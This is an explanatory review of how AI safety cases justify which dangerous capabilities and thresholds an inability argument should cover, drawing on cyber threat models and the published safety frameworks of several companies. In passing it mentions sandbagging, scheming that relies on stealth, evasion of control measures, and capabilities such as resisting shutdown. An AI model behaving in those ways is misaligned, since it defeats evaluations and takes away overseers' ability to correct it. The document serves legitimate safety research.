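# Which capabilities and thresholds an AI inability argument should cover, and how the choice is justified

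## What is an inability argument, and why does it depend on which capabilities are chosen?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and other safety-critical industries, including aviation and rail, later adopted it. An engineer who writes a safety case has to explain why the tests a system passed and the design rules it follows make it acceptably safe. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

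Interest in applying safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, has grown since 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts: scope (which system, under what conditions of use), objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments and evidence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

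In an inability argument, a developer claims that an AI system could not cause serious harm even with no safeguards in place, for instance if the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and anyone could download and alter them. This is the simplest argument that a safety case for AI can contain. The claim is about dangerous capabilities, which are things a system can do, or help a person do, that could lead to severe harm. Developers already rely on this argument, mostly without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that anyone who cites capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument.

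Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of safety argument and illustrate each with a reason a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk, like a system that lacks the ability to do harm. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, like a system that may be capable of harm but is stopped by monitoring or isolation. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber simply does not steal, like a system that could do harm but behaves well. In a deference argument, the head of the security service vouches for the diamond, and people likewise accept a credible AI adviser's word that another system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in roughly this order as systems become more powerful.

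### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues also state the standard inability argument as six premises. The argument relies on a red team, a group of people who act as attackers. The label after each premise shows whether it concerns the choice of capabilities and thresholds or the testing.

1. The red team has identified strategies by which users, or the system itself, could cause unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted the system. (Choice)
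2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity, such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. (Choice)
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on, for example, human demonstrations of the task. (Testing)
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at those tasks. (Testing)
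5. The system will go on failing them as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period of use. (Testing)
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the system at finding harmful strategies. (Choice)

The testing premises can fail even when the red team has chosen the right tasks. Capability elicitation, the attempt to get a model's best performance, may fall short because there were too few demonstrations or because the model would succeed by a method they don't show. A result can also become outdated when new scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan or use tools, improves performance, as it has substantially in the past. One remedy is a safety margin, a gap between the test result that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. But choosing the size of that gap is part of choosing the threshold, so doubts about the testing also make it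 less clear where the threshold should be.

If the red team's list omits a route to harm, no test will reveal the omission, however well the evaluators run it. Developers must also choose a score threshold for each proxy task. Clymer and colleagues give the example of terrorists who ask a chatbot for a bioweapon recipe, and pair it with the proxy task of scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The 50% figure is only illustrative, but a developer who actually used it would need a reason from outside the question set for choosing 50% rather than 30%.

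*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) also requires that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. The argument fails if a system can do the dangerous task in some unanticipated way without being able to do the proxy. Clymer and colleagues also suggest, for a system that makes money and copies itself across the internet, testing whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A system that could not open an account but could earn money in some other way would fail the test and still be dangerous.

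Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so their premise about competitiveness requires only that the red team do about as well as the people or systems it stands in for. To defend even that, a developer has to say who the attackers would be, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart think the premise may be defensible for human misuse if evaluators can find every route the attackers could find, which is difficult when the attacker is a state. They think it is much less likely to be defensible for AI systems acting on their own, which may notice routes that no human has thought of. Clymer and colleagues address this problem by testing how well the system plans, since a poor planner is unlikely to devise new strategies. This is reasonable for weak systems, but it no longer applies once a system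 plans well.

### From acceptable risk to a test score

Five links connect a judgement about how much harm is tolerable to a test score. A short cyber example, adapted from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), illustrates them.

| Link | What it settles | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | How much harm, and how likely, is tolerable | Releasing the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk |
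| Threat model | A route to harm: who acts, by what means, against what target | A technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure |
| Capability threshold | The level of capability above which the system needs added safeguards | The system raises the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Proxy task | What evaluators can safely test | Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string |
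| Test score | The result that decides | The system scores no higher than an apprentice does |

The developer reads the table from the bottom up. Because the system scored no higher than an apprentice, the developer concludes that it cannot lift a non-expert to that level, and therefore that this threat model is no cause for concern. Once the developer has dealt with every other threat model in the same way, it concludes that the cyber risk is acceptable. Each step needs its own justification. A low score on the puzzles is evidence about attacks on power stations only if the puzzles demand the same skills as the real attack. The apprentice's score is the baseline for comparison, and somebody has to measure or estimate it. The apprentice threshold itself concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the AI system than without it.

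The acceptable level of risk, at the top of the chain, is the least settled part. Goemans and colleagues leave the acceptable level of cyber risk outside their paper because setting it is a value judgment that also has to take the system's benefits into account. They state the objective in words because, in their view, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. Buhl and colleagues do give a sample threshold, under which the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. But a developer can't tell from that figure whether apprentice-level skill at finding software flaws is too much.

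The difficulty is that a capability threshold limits what a system can do, whereas a risk threshold limits harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples of risk thresholds from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The same AI capability can produce more or less harm depending on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They still recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now,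 because capabilities are easier to measure, and use risk thresholds to help set those capability thresholds.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that this substitution makes safety measures harder to justify and calibrate, because they are no longer tied directly to concrete accident or harm scenarios. It also finds that developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists, and measure it from different baselines. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), industry thresholds often don't specify whether they describe the model's raw ability or its ability in the hands of a particular attacker. A model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets when an expert directs it may be unable to do so for a novice, so an evaluator who tests only the novice's case will underestimate the risk.

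### Meeting one's own thresholds is not yet a safety case

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy naming the capabilities the company tracks, its thresholds and its responses. Buhl and colleagues accept that a framework can form the basis of a safety case, but they consider an inability argument incomplete if it rests only on tests showing that the system is below every threshold for the dangerous capabilities listed in the framework. Those results show that the developer kept to its own policy. A safety case also has to justify the policy by explaining why these are the right capabilities and why a system below these thresholds is safe enough to release in the way proposed.

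Buhl and colleagues call this justification "a core challenge of inability arguments". They list five sources of evidence: threat modelling, expert elicitation (a structured way to collect and combine experts' numerical judgements), human uplift studies, forecasting and public input. They judged all five to be at a relatively early stage in 2024.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare requirements or check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some of this variation could be legitimate, since a company that publishes its model weights ought to set stricter thresholds than one that keeps them private. But if two companies release comparable systems in comparable ways and set different thresholds, at least one of them should explain why. *Open Problems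 in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current threshold definitions as largely qualitative or capability-based, so most have no stated link to any amount of harm.

Researchers disagree even earlier, about what should count as a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples, while Buhl and colleagues give hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or tens of thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the safety engineering tradition, object that it remains unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify and who decides.

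### Why no list of tests is complete on its face

Better drafting would not remove the difficulty behind these disputes, which is that a general-purpose AI system has no finite list of uses and so no finite list of misuses to check it against. Buhl and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually for a system that many people use for open-ended purposes. An evaluator can show that a system has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it has none requires knowing that the list of tests omits nothing important, which the list itself cannot establish. Goemans and colleagues regard uncertainty about whether the list is complete as "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

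Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to narrow the claim by writing safety cases for specific applications instead of general release. This makes the list of scenarios manageable, but it fits awkwardly with an inability argument. If the system is safe only because people use it for one purpose, something has to keep them to that purpose, so the developer is relying on a safeguard.

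Another way is to argue that every route to harm requires a particular "bottleneck" ability, so a system without it is safe whatever else it can do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines an argument of this form about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument is that scheming cannot cause harm unless the system has stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and its circumstances). The paper calls it surprising that no proof was given that all the pathways to harm require those two abilities. The complete safety case fills this gap by splitting the argument by pathway and adding controls, so it no longer relies on inability alone. A bottleneck argument therefore shortens the list of tests, but it requires a claim about every pathway that is no easier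 to establish.

The gaps matter more for more capable systems. The AI Security Institute considers its own template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It warns that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds, because evaluators become less sure that the tests reflect the capabilities that matter, and that the thresholds are valid, since a system could be unsafe while still below them. Sandbagging, where a system deliberately underperforms, also becomes a more serious concern. In the cyber example, a model that solves almost none of the exercises is probably harmless even if the apprentice level was a poor choice of threshold. If a model falls just short of the apprentice's score, the case that it is safe depends almost entirely on that choice, and the template does not consider what appropriate thresholds would be.

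Frontier systems have been moving into the range where the warning applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed their thresholds. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments strong for weak systems but poor at scaling, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on their list. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect other arguments to become the main focus in the long run. Even then, developers will have to make claims about inability, because arguing from control means claiming that users and the system cannot evade the control measures. A developer making that claim must decide which evasion skills to test and how much of each would be too much.

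## How does threat modelling produce a list of capabilities to test?

To decide which capabilities to test, a developer identifies the threat models that could lead to serious harm and works out what an AI system would have to be able to do for each attack to succeed. Goemans and colleagues work through this procedure in their cyber template, starting with a claim about the safety of the whole system and ending with a skill that one kind of attacker lacks.

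### From the top claim to a named capability

Goemans and colleagues first divide the overall safety claim by type of risk, with separate branches for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A developer who does this must also claim that no major type of risk is missing, and that risks acceptable on their own do not add up to an unacceptable one. They leave both claims outside their paper and follow the cyber branch.

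Goemans and colleagues then split cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders understand and currently observe, and novel attacks, which would use speculative AI capabilities in ways nobody yet knows. A developer can list conventional attacks from past experience and test whether the system could help with them. Nobody can write a test for an unknown method, so Goemans and colleagues deal with novel attacks by monitoring for them after release. They noted in 2024 that no earlier language model had led to a novel attack.

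The template treats conventional and novel attacks as opposites, so together they cover every possible attack as a matter of logic. They do so only because the novel category includes whatever the developer failed to think of. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring the system and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. These are safeguards, which an inability argument is supposed to do without, so the template relies on inability for conventional attacks only.

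Goemans and colleagues list the conventional attacks by combining a type of attacker, a means of attack and a type of target. In their example, an attack on critical national infrastructure, the technical non-expert is someone such as a data analyst or engineer who has little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to carry out the attack. The next type up is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience but the same money and time. The two differ in skill, so the developer has to ask whether the AI system could supply it.

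The capability to test is therefore finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (weaknesses that let someone into a system without permission) well enough to bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues treat finding and exploiting as separate skills and give each its own set of proxy tasks.

Goemans and colleagues count an attacker as receiving uplift only if the AI system raises the attacker to the level of a more skilled type. This definition excludes an apprentice who uses AI to launch a thousand times as many attacks, each no better than before. It also excludes the most capable states, which have no higher level to reach. They acknowledge the problem of volume and call for a framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks.

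### How quickly the combinations multiply

The worked case is one of many. Goemans and colleagues define seven types of attacker, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced nation state. They also list three means (finding and exploiting flaws, sending personalised phishing messages, and writing malware) and three types of target (critical infrastructure, critical infrastructure with hardened defences, and everything else), and they say that these examples are not exhaustive. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build a similar scheme from existing classifications and get 560 combinations, which implies 16 infrastructure sectors as targets.

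| What the developer adds | Goemans and colleagues | Threat models so far | Murray and colleagues | Threat models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 7 types | 7 | 5 levels | 5 |
| Means | 3 examples | 21 | 7 types of attack | 35 |
| Target | 3 types | 63 | 16 sectors | 560 |

Every threat model on the list needs its own tests, or an argument that another test covers it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) shortened their list in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list over several rounds. The final list has nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing messages to espionage by the most capable states.

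These rules suit the report's purpose, which is to estimate the yearly damage from representative attacks, but they are less suitable for an inability argument. Murray and colleagues drop attacks on critical infrastructure by amateurs because amateurs are generally unable to carry them out. In the scenarios they keep, the only attackers who target infrastructure are one level below the top. The case they drop is very close to the example Goemans and colleagues chose. A developer making an inability argument needs to know whether amateurs could attack infrastructure with the system's help, and a rule based on what amateurs can do today removes that case before anyone has tested it. Similarly, a developer who leaves out the cases where it expects AI to help little has assumed part of what it set out to show.

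Murray and colleagues capture some of this. They include two pairs of scenarios in which the same attackers face a smaller and then a larger target, to see whether AI lets them take on better-defended victims. Their results also bear on the problem of volume, because in their models AI increased harm through the number of attackers and the number of attempts, as well as the chance of success and the damage per attack. No single factor dominated across the scenarios. A list of capabilities that covered only skill would miss much of that. The numbers are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions.

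### Is it enough to test the easiest threat models?

Goemans and colleagues suggest another way to shorten the work, which is to test at least the "easiest" threat models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities that could still cause harm. They argue that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern anywhere else.

The shortcut works if the harder harms always require the easier capabilities. Suppose that nobody can sabotage a power station without first finding a flaw in its network. A system that can't find flaws even in simple networks then can't sabotage the power station by itself, so one simple test rules out a whole group of threat models. But if a system can be weak at the easy step and strong at the hard one, the developer would see it fail the easy test, stop testing, and miss the more dangerous skill.

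Barnett and Thiergart question the same kind of assumption about future models. Developers who want advance warning look for precursor capabilities, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some of these sequences are predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can yet show rigorously that a precursor has to come first. Murray and colleagues also assume an order, treating a model that solves a hard benchmark task as able to solve all the easier ones. They do this to simplify their questions to experts, and say that future work could relax this assumption.

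Test results support the assumption only in part. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges that had never been public. The model solved both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate fell as difficulty rose, as the shortcut requires, but it solved a hard challenge while failing half of the easy ones.

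The differences between skills were larger. The model succeeded at 40% of challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible) and 30% of those in writing malware, but only 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. Attackers usually have to gather information and break in before they have an intrusion to hide, so the model did better at a later stage of an attack than at the earlier ones. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands, where the model often made mistakes. The samples are small and the model is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that skills may rank differently in difficulty for a model than for people.

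Newer models are far stronger but still uneven. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. In three of ten attempts, it also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, although that attack has only seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

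AISI cautioned that the model's failure to complete "Cooling Tower" did not necessarily show that it was unable to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the exercise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had completed the exercise in three of ten attempts. More generally, AISI remarks that AI easily completes some tasks that people find hard but struggles with others that people do quickly. Neither exercise had active defenders, so the results do not show how the model would do against a well-defended network.

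Frontier systems tested on another set of simulated networks, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), showed a similar pattern. They could find flaws, exploit them and extend an intrusion, but could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

Uneven capabilities matter most when a person works with the system. A system that fails at an easy step can't complete the attack alone, but a person who can do that step may need help only with the hard one. More skilled attackers can do more of the easy steps themselves, so a test built around a non-expert gives the least evidence about threat models with skilled attackers, the ones the shortcut is supposed to cover. A developer who wants to use the shortcut should test at least one threat model for each type of attacker, or explain why no attacker could make up for the system's weak point.

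### Finding the steps that hold attackers back

Developers can also choose capabilities by looking at which parts of an attack are hardest for attackers. Security analysts describe a cyberattack as a chain of stages, and a widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use it to find the stages where help from AI would matter most. Some stages take so much time and expertise that only well-resourced groups can attempt the whole attack. The researchers see the main danger as AI greatly reducing the time and expertise those stages take.

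One study started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and data on other incidents. From these it selected seven types of attack, based on how common each was, how much harm it did and how likely AI was to help. The seven included phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown software flaws.

To check which stages were expensive, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to study 13 major attacks since 2010, including the 2010 Stuxnet sabotage and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The experts estimated, in days of work and direct expenses, what each stage would cost a Google security expert of median skill who repeated the attack without AI tools. They saw a colleague's estimate or comments before settling on a final figure. Rodriguez and colleagues then converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck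 if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious tool | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets the tool to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
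| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 18% |

These shares suggest what to test first. If an AI system did all the work of weaponization for free, the cost of an attack would fall by about a third on average. Doing the same for installation would cut it by about 3%. Rodriguez and colleagues then selected their 50 challenges to test skills that matter at the bottlenecks. They also found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected evading detection and maintaining access to a compromised system, where AI showed considerable potential.

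A stage can be worth testing for reasons other than its expense. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing three kinds of capability: those that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. The third kind covers the attacks that Goemans and colleagues' definition of uplift leaves out.

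Gekker and colleagues also show how much the list depends on the attacker. In their example, a software developer who works at a critical infrastructure facility attacks it from inside. This person can already program and knows the target, so neither programming nor outside reconnaissance is a critical capability. The critical capability is moving between machines on the network while still being able to run malicious code. Reconnaissance was the second most common bottleneck in the Google survey, but an AI developer worried about insiders could reasonably leave it off the list.

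The same dependence limits how well the survey applies to Goemans and colleagues' non-expert, because the experts estimated costs for someone with professional skills. Installation might take such a person a few days but stop a data analyst completely. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the chance that a given attacker gets through each step, which would capture this kind of barrier even where the estimated cost is low. All 13 cases in the survey are attacks that became public, so it can't show what holds attackers back on a route that nobody has reported.

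### What if a route is missing from the list?

All of these methods sort and rank routes to harm that somebody has already thought of. Gekker and colleagues say that defining every threat model in advance is often unfeasible, and advise developers to keep refining the list while they build the tests. But a developer eventually has to decide that the list is good enough to support releasing the system. Several proposals aim to make that decision more defensible, but nobody has yet tested most of them on completeness.

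One is outside review. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a developer should base its choice of threat models on work by authoritative third parties, or have outsiders check it. Murray and colleagues tested what a reviewer can catch by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates for one scenario, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one person and tested whether he noticed wrong entries. Missing entries are harder to notice. Researchers could test for this by deleting a known scenario from a list and seeing whether reviewers asked for it. Even reviewers who passed would not know about methods that have never been made public.

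Goemans and colleagues recommend working with governments, especially national cybersecurity authorities, to cover attack methods that states may keep secret for national security. Such methods don't fit either of the template's categories well. Developers haven't observed them, so they aren't conventional in the template's sense, but they don't depend on speculative AI capabilities either. An official who knew about a secret method could tell the developer to test a particular skill. This helps only with methods that the government knows and is willing to discuss, which may exclude a rival state's best techniques. The developer might also be unable to publish its reasons for adding the test, so outsiders would have to take the choice on trust.

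Goemans and colleagues mention two systematic methods that engineers in other industries use to find hazards, which could help to show that no major type of risk is missing. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, engineers take each part of a system and ask how it could fail and what would follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they look at how people and machines control a process and ask which commands would be unsafe. Murray and colleagues borrow from a related method, fault tree analysis, which starts from a harmful outcome and works backwards to the events that could combine to cause it.

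These methods make it harder to overlook a step, but an analyst must first be able to describe a component, a control process or a harmful outcome, which is difficult for a general-purpose system. More detail can also make coverage worse. Murray and colleagues warn that an analyst who breaks a step into specific pathways "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities" that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. Partly for this reason, their cyber models estimate the chance of success for broad types of step instead of mapping every path through a particular network.

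Monitoring is the only one of these replies meant for attacks nobody could have predicted. Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer monitors how people use the system and how the wider threat is changing, that it will revise the safety case if something new appears, and that it can take the system offline quickly in an emergency. They also warn that harm may happen faster than anyone can notice and respond. If an attack does its damage in an hour and the developer learns of it the next day, a shutdown can only prevent later attacks. Developers also have strong incentives not to withdraw a product from the market. If they have published a model's weights, they may be unable to see how people use it, and they can't recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight at the start, so it would depend more on the initial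 list of capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that the list may be incomplete and ask developers to say so. Under their proposal, a developer that relies on evaluations would publish the assumptions behind them, including that it has considered every relevant route to harm, and would justify each one to third-party experts. If a justification fell short, the developer could still run the tests and learn from them, but could not use the results to argue that the system is safe. A regulator could then see where the argument is weak, but would still not know which routes are missing. Barnett and Thiergart would keep discussion of new routes to harm out of public view, because it could give attackers ideas.

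Their proposal is also much stricter than it appears. They want regulators to halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. But they think it is infeasible to justify a claim of complete coverage for future models that might cause harm on their own initiative, because nobody can predict when a model will find a route to harm that its evaluators missed. A regulator who accepted both points would have to halt the development of any system with a serious risk of causing harm on its own initiative, whatever its test results.

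## Which capabilities have developers and regulators chosen, and by what criteria?

Threat modelling identifies many more routes to harm than a developer can set thresholds for, so each published safety framework covers only a handful of areas. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI-testing non-profit METR, lists twelve developers with such frameworks and puts capability thresholds first among the components they share. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Many other companies modelled theirs on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

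Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 that July. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties in the EU's AI Act. To meet these rules, OpenAI assesses four kinds of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

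| Area | OpenAI, own framework | OpenAI, for the EU and California | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, threat models unfinished | None | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | None | Threshold |
| Manipulation | None | Listed, no threshold | None | Exploratory threshold |
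| Automated AI research | Threshold | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Threshold |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Research only | Mostly exploratory thresholds | Threshold | Lower-level threshold |

The three companies' own frameworks agree on only two areas: biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. They differ partly because each company sets a different threshold for harm. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. In its own framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For legal purposes, it includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's definition requires the most harm and its framework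 omits the most areas, while OpenAI's legal document requires the least harm and omits the fewest.

The definition of harm seems to have had much less effect on where the thresholds lie. The minimum damage in dollars is more than a hundred times lower in OpenAI's legal definition than in its own framework, yet OpenAI uses nearly the same wording for the upper two levels of biological and chemical capability in both documents. A system able to help a novice make a biological weapon is plausibly dangerous under either definition, but the similar wording also suggests that OpenAI didn't derive the thresholds from an amount of harm.

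### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives the most explicit test for putting a capability on the list. It tracks a capability, which means measuring it at each major release and preparing safeguards in advance, only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: somebody can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
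3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale given above.
4. Net new: nobody could produce the outcome at that scale, with that type of attacker or at that cost, using the tools available without frontier AI (OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a reference year).
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

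A capability that fails one of these criteria can still become a "Research Category". OpenAI then works on threat models and tests for it, but sets no threshold that a model must stay below. The current research categories include nuclear and radiological weapons, acting for long periods without human direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging.

The other two companies describe their selection more briefly. Google DeepMind chose the areas where early research suggested severe risks were most likely to arise, and says it keeps looking for others. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, to state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic's policy itself lists thresholds but gives no general test of this kind.

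### Is persuasion dangerous enough to track?

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Five months later, DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025).

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit its criteria, but does not say which ones it fails. It also says that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and points to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations and its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

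Severity is the most obvious candidate. OpenAI's definition covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a stolen election would not qualify as severe by itself, however serious people thought it. A campaign that incited mass killing would qualify, but OpenAI would need a plausible account of how the model's persuasive skill could lead to the killings.

Whether persuasion is net new depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Propaganda is much older than AI, but the criterion allows for changes in scale, attacker and cost, so one person holding a million tailored conversations at once could count as net new.

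Persuasion also seems to fit the last criterion poorly, because a campaign usually takes time and other people can respond to it. Google DeepMind similarly expects harm from manipulation to come more slowly than other harms, and considers social defences against large-scale misuse viable. But it uses these points only to argue against very costly security for the model, and keeps its manipulation threshold. So the two companies may agree about how the harm works but disagree about whether a safety framework should cover a slow and partly reversible harm.

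Measurement is the harder problem for DeepMind. A model reaches its threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale. Researchers can test the first part by having volunteers talk to the model and measuring how much their views or actions change. But a large effect would not show how many people a real campaign would reach, whether the change would last, or what the people would then do. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

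OpenAI has since put manipulation back on its list because the law requires it, though without a threshold. In its document for the EU and California, OpenAI says that its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, which may be visible only as a pattern across many accounts. But it is a safeguard, so it doesn't show that a model lacks the capability. Without a threshold, OpenAI also can't claim that a model falls below one, so it needs another kind of argument that its models are safe with respect to manipulation.

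### What happens to risks that nobody can test?

The "measurable" criterion in OpenAI's framework can leave out severe risks that are hard to test. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its research list while stating that nuclear risks are probably of "substantially greater severity".

OpenAI's reasons are practical. The expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a language model cannot supply.

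The physical barrier is a much better reason than secrecy for a safety case. If nobody can get the material, a model's knowledge of weapon design adds little danger, even if the model would score well on a test. Secrecy explains why OpenAI has no test, but it is not evidence that a model lacks the capability. A developer who treated an untested capability as absent would be making an inability argument without evidence.

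To address these risks, OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, checks how well the refusals work, and plans to consult US national security officials. These safeguards may be adequate, but they are not evidence of inability.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for not tracking a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources. It says the threat models are not yet mature enough. Ease of testing also influences Anthropic's choice. Its threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic says it tests only AI research for now, partly because this is easier to assess and partly because automated AI research could quickly bring about all the other threats on its list.

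There is a good case for keeping untestable capabilities out of the part of a framework that triggers action. If nobody can tell whether a model has reached a threshold, staff will either ignore the threshold or argue about it at every release. DeepMind's exploratory threshold for manipulation carries this risk, though it does oblige the company to ask whether a model has reached it. The "measurable" criterion is therefore a reasonable way to decide which capabilities get a threshold. But a safety case should not leave out a risk just because it can't be measured, so a developer who uses the criterion still has to argue separately about everything it removed.

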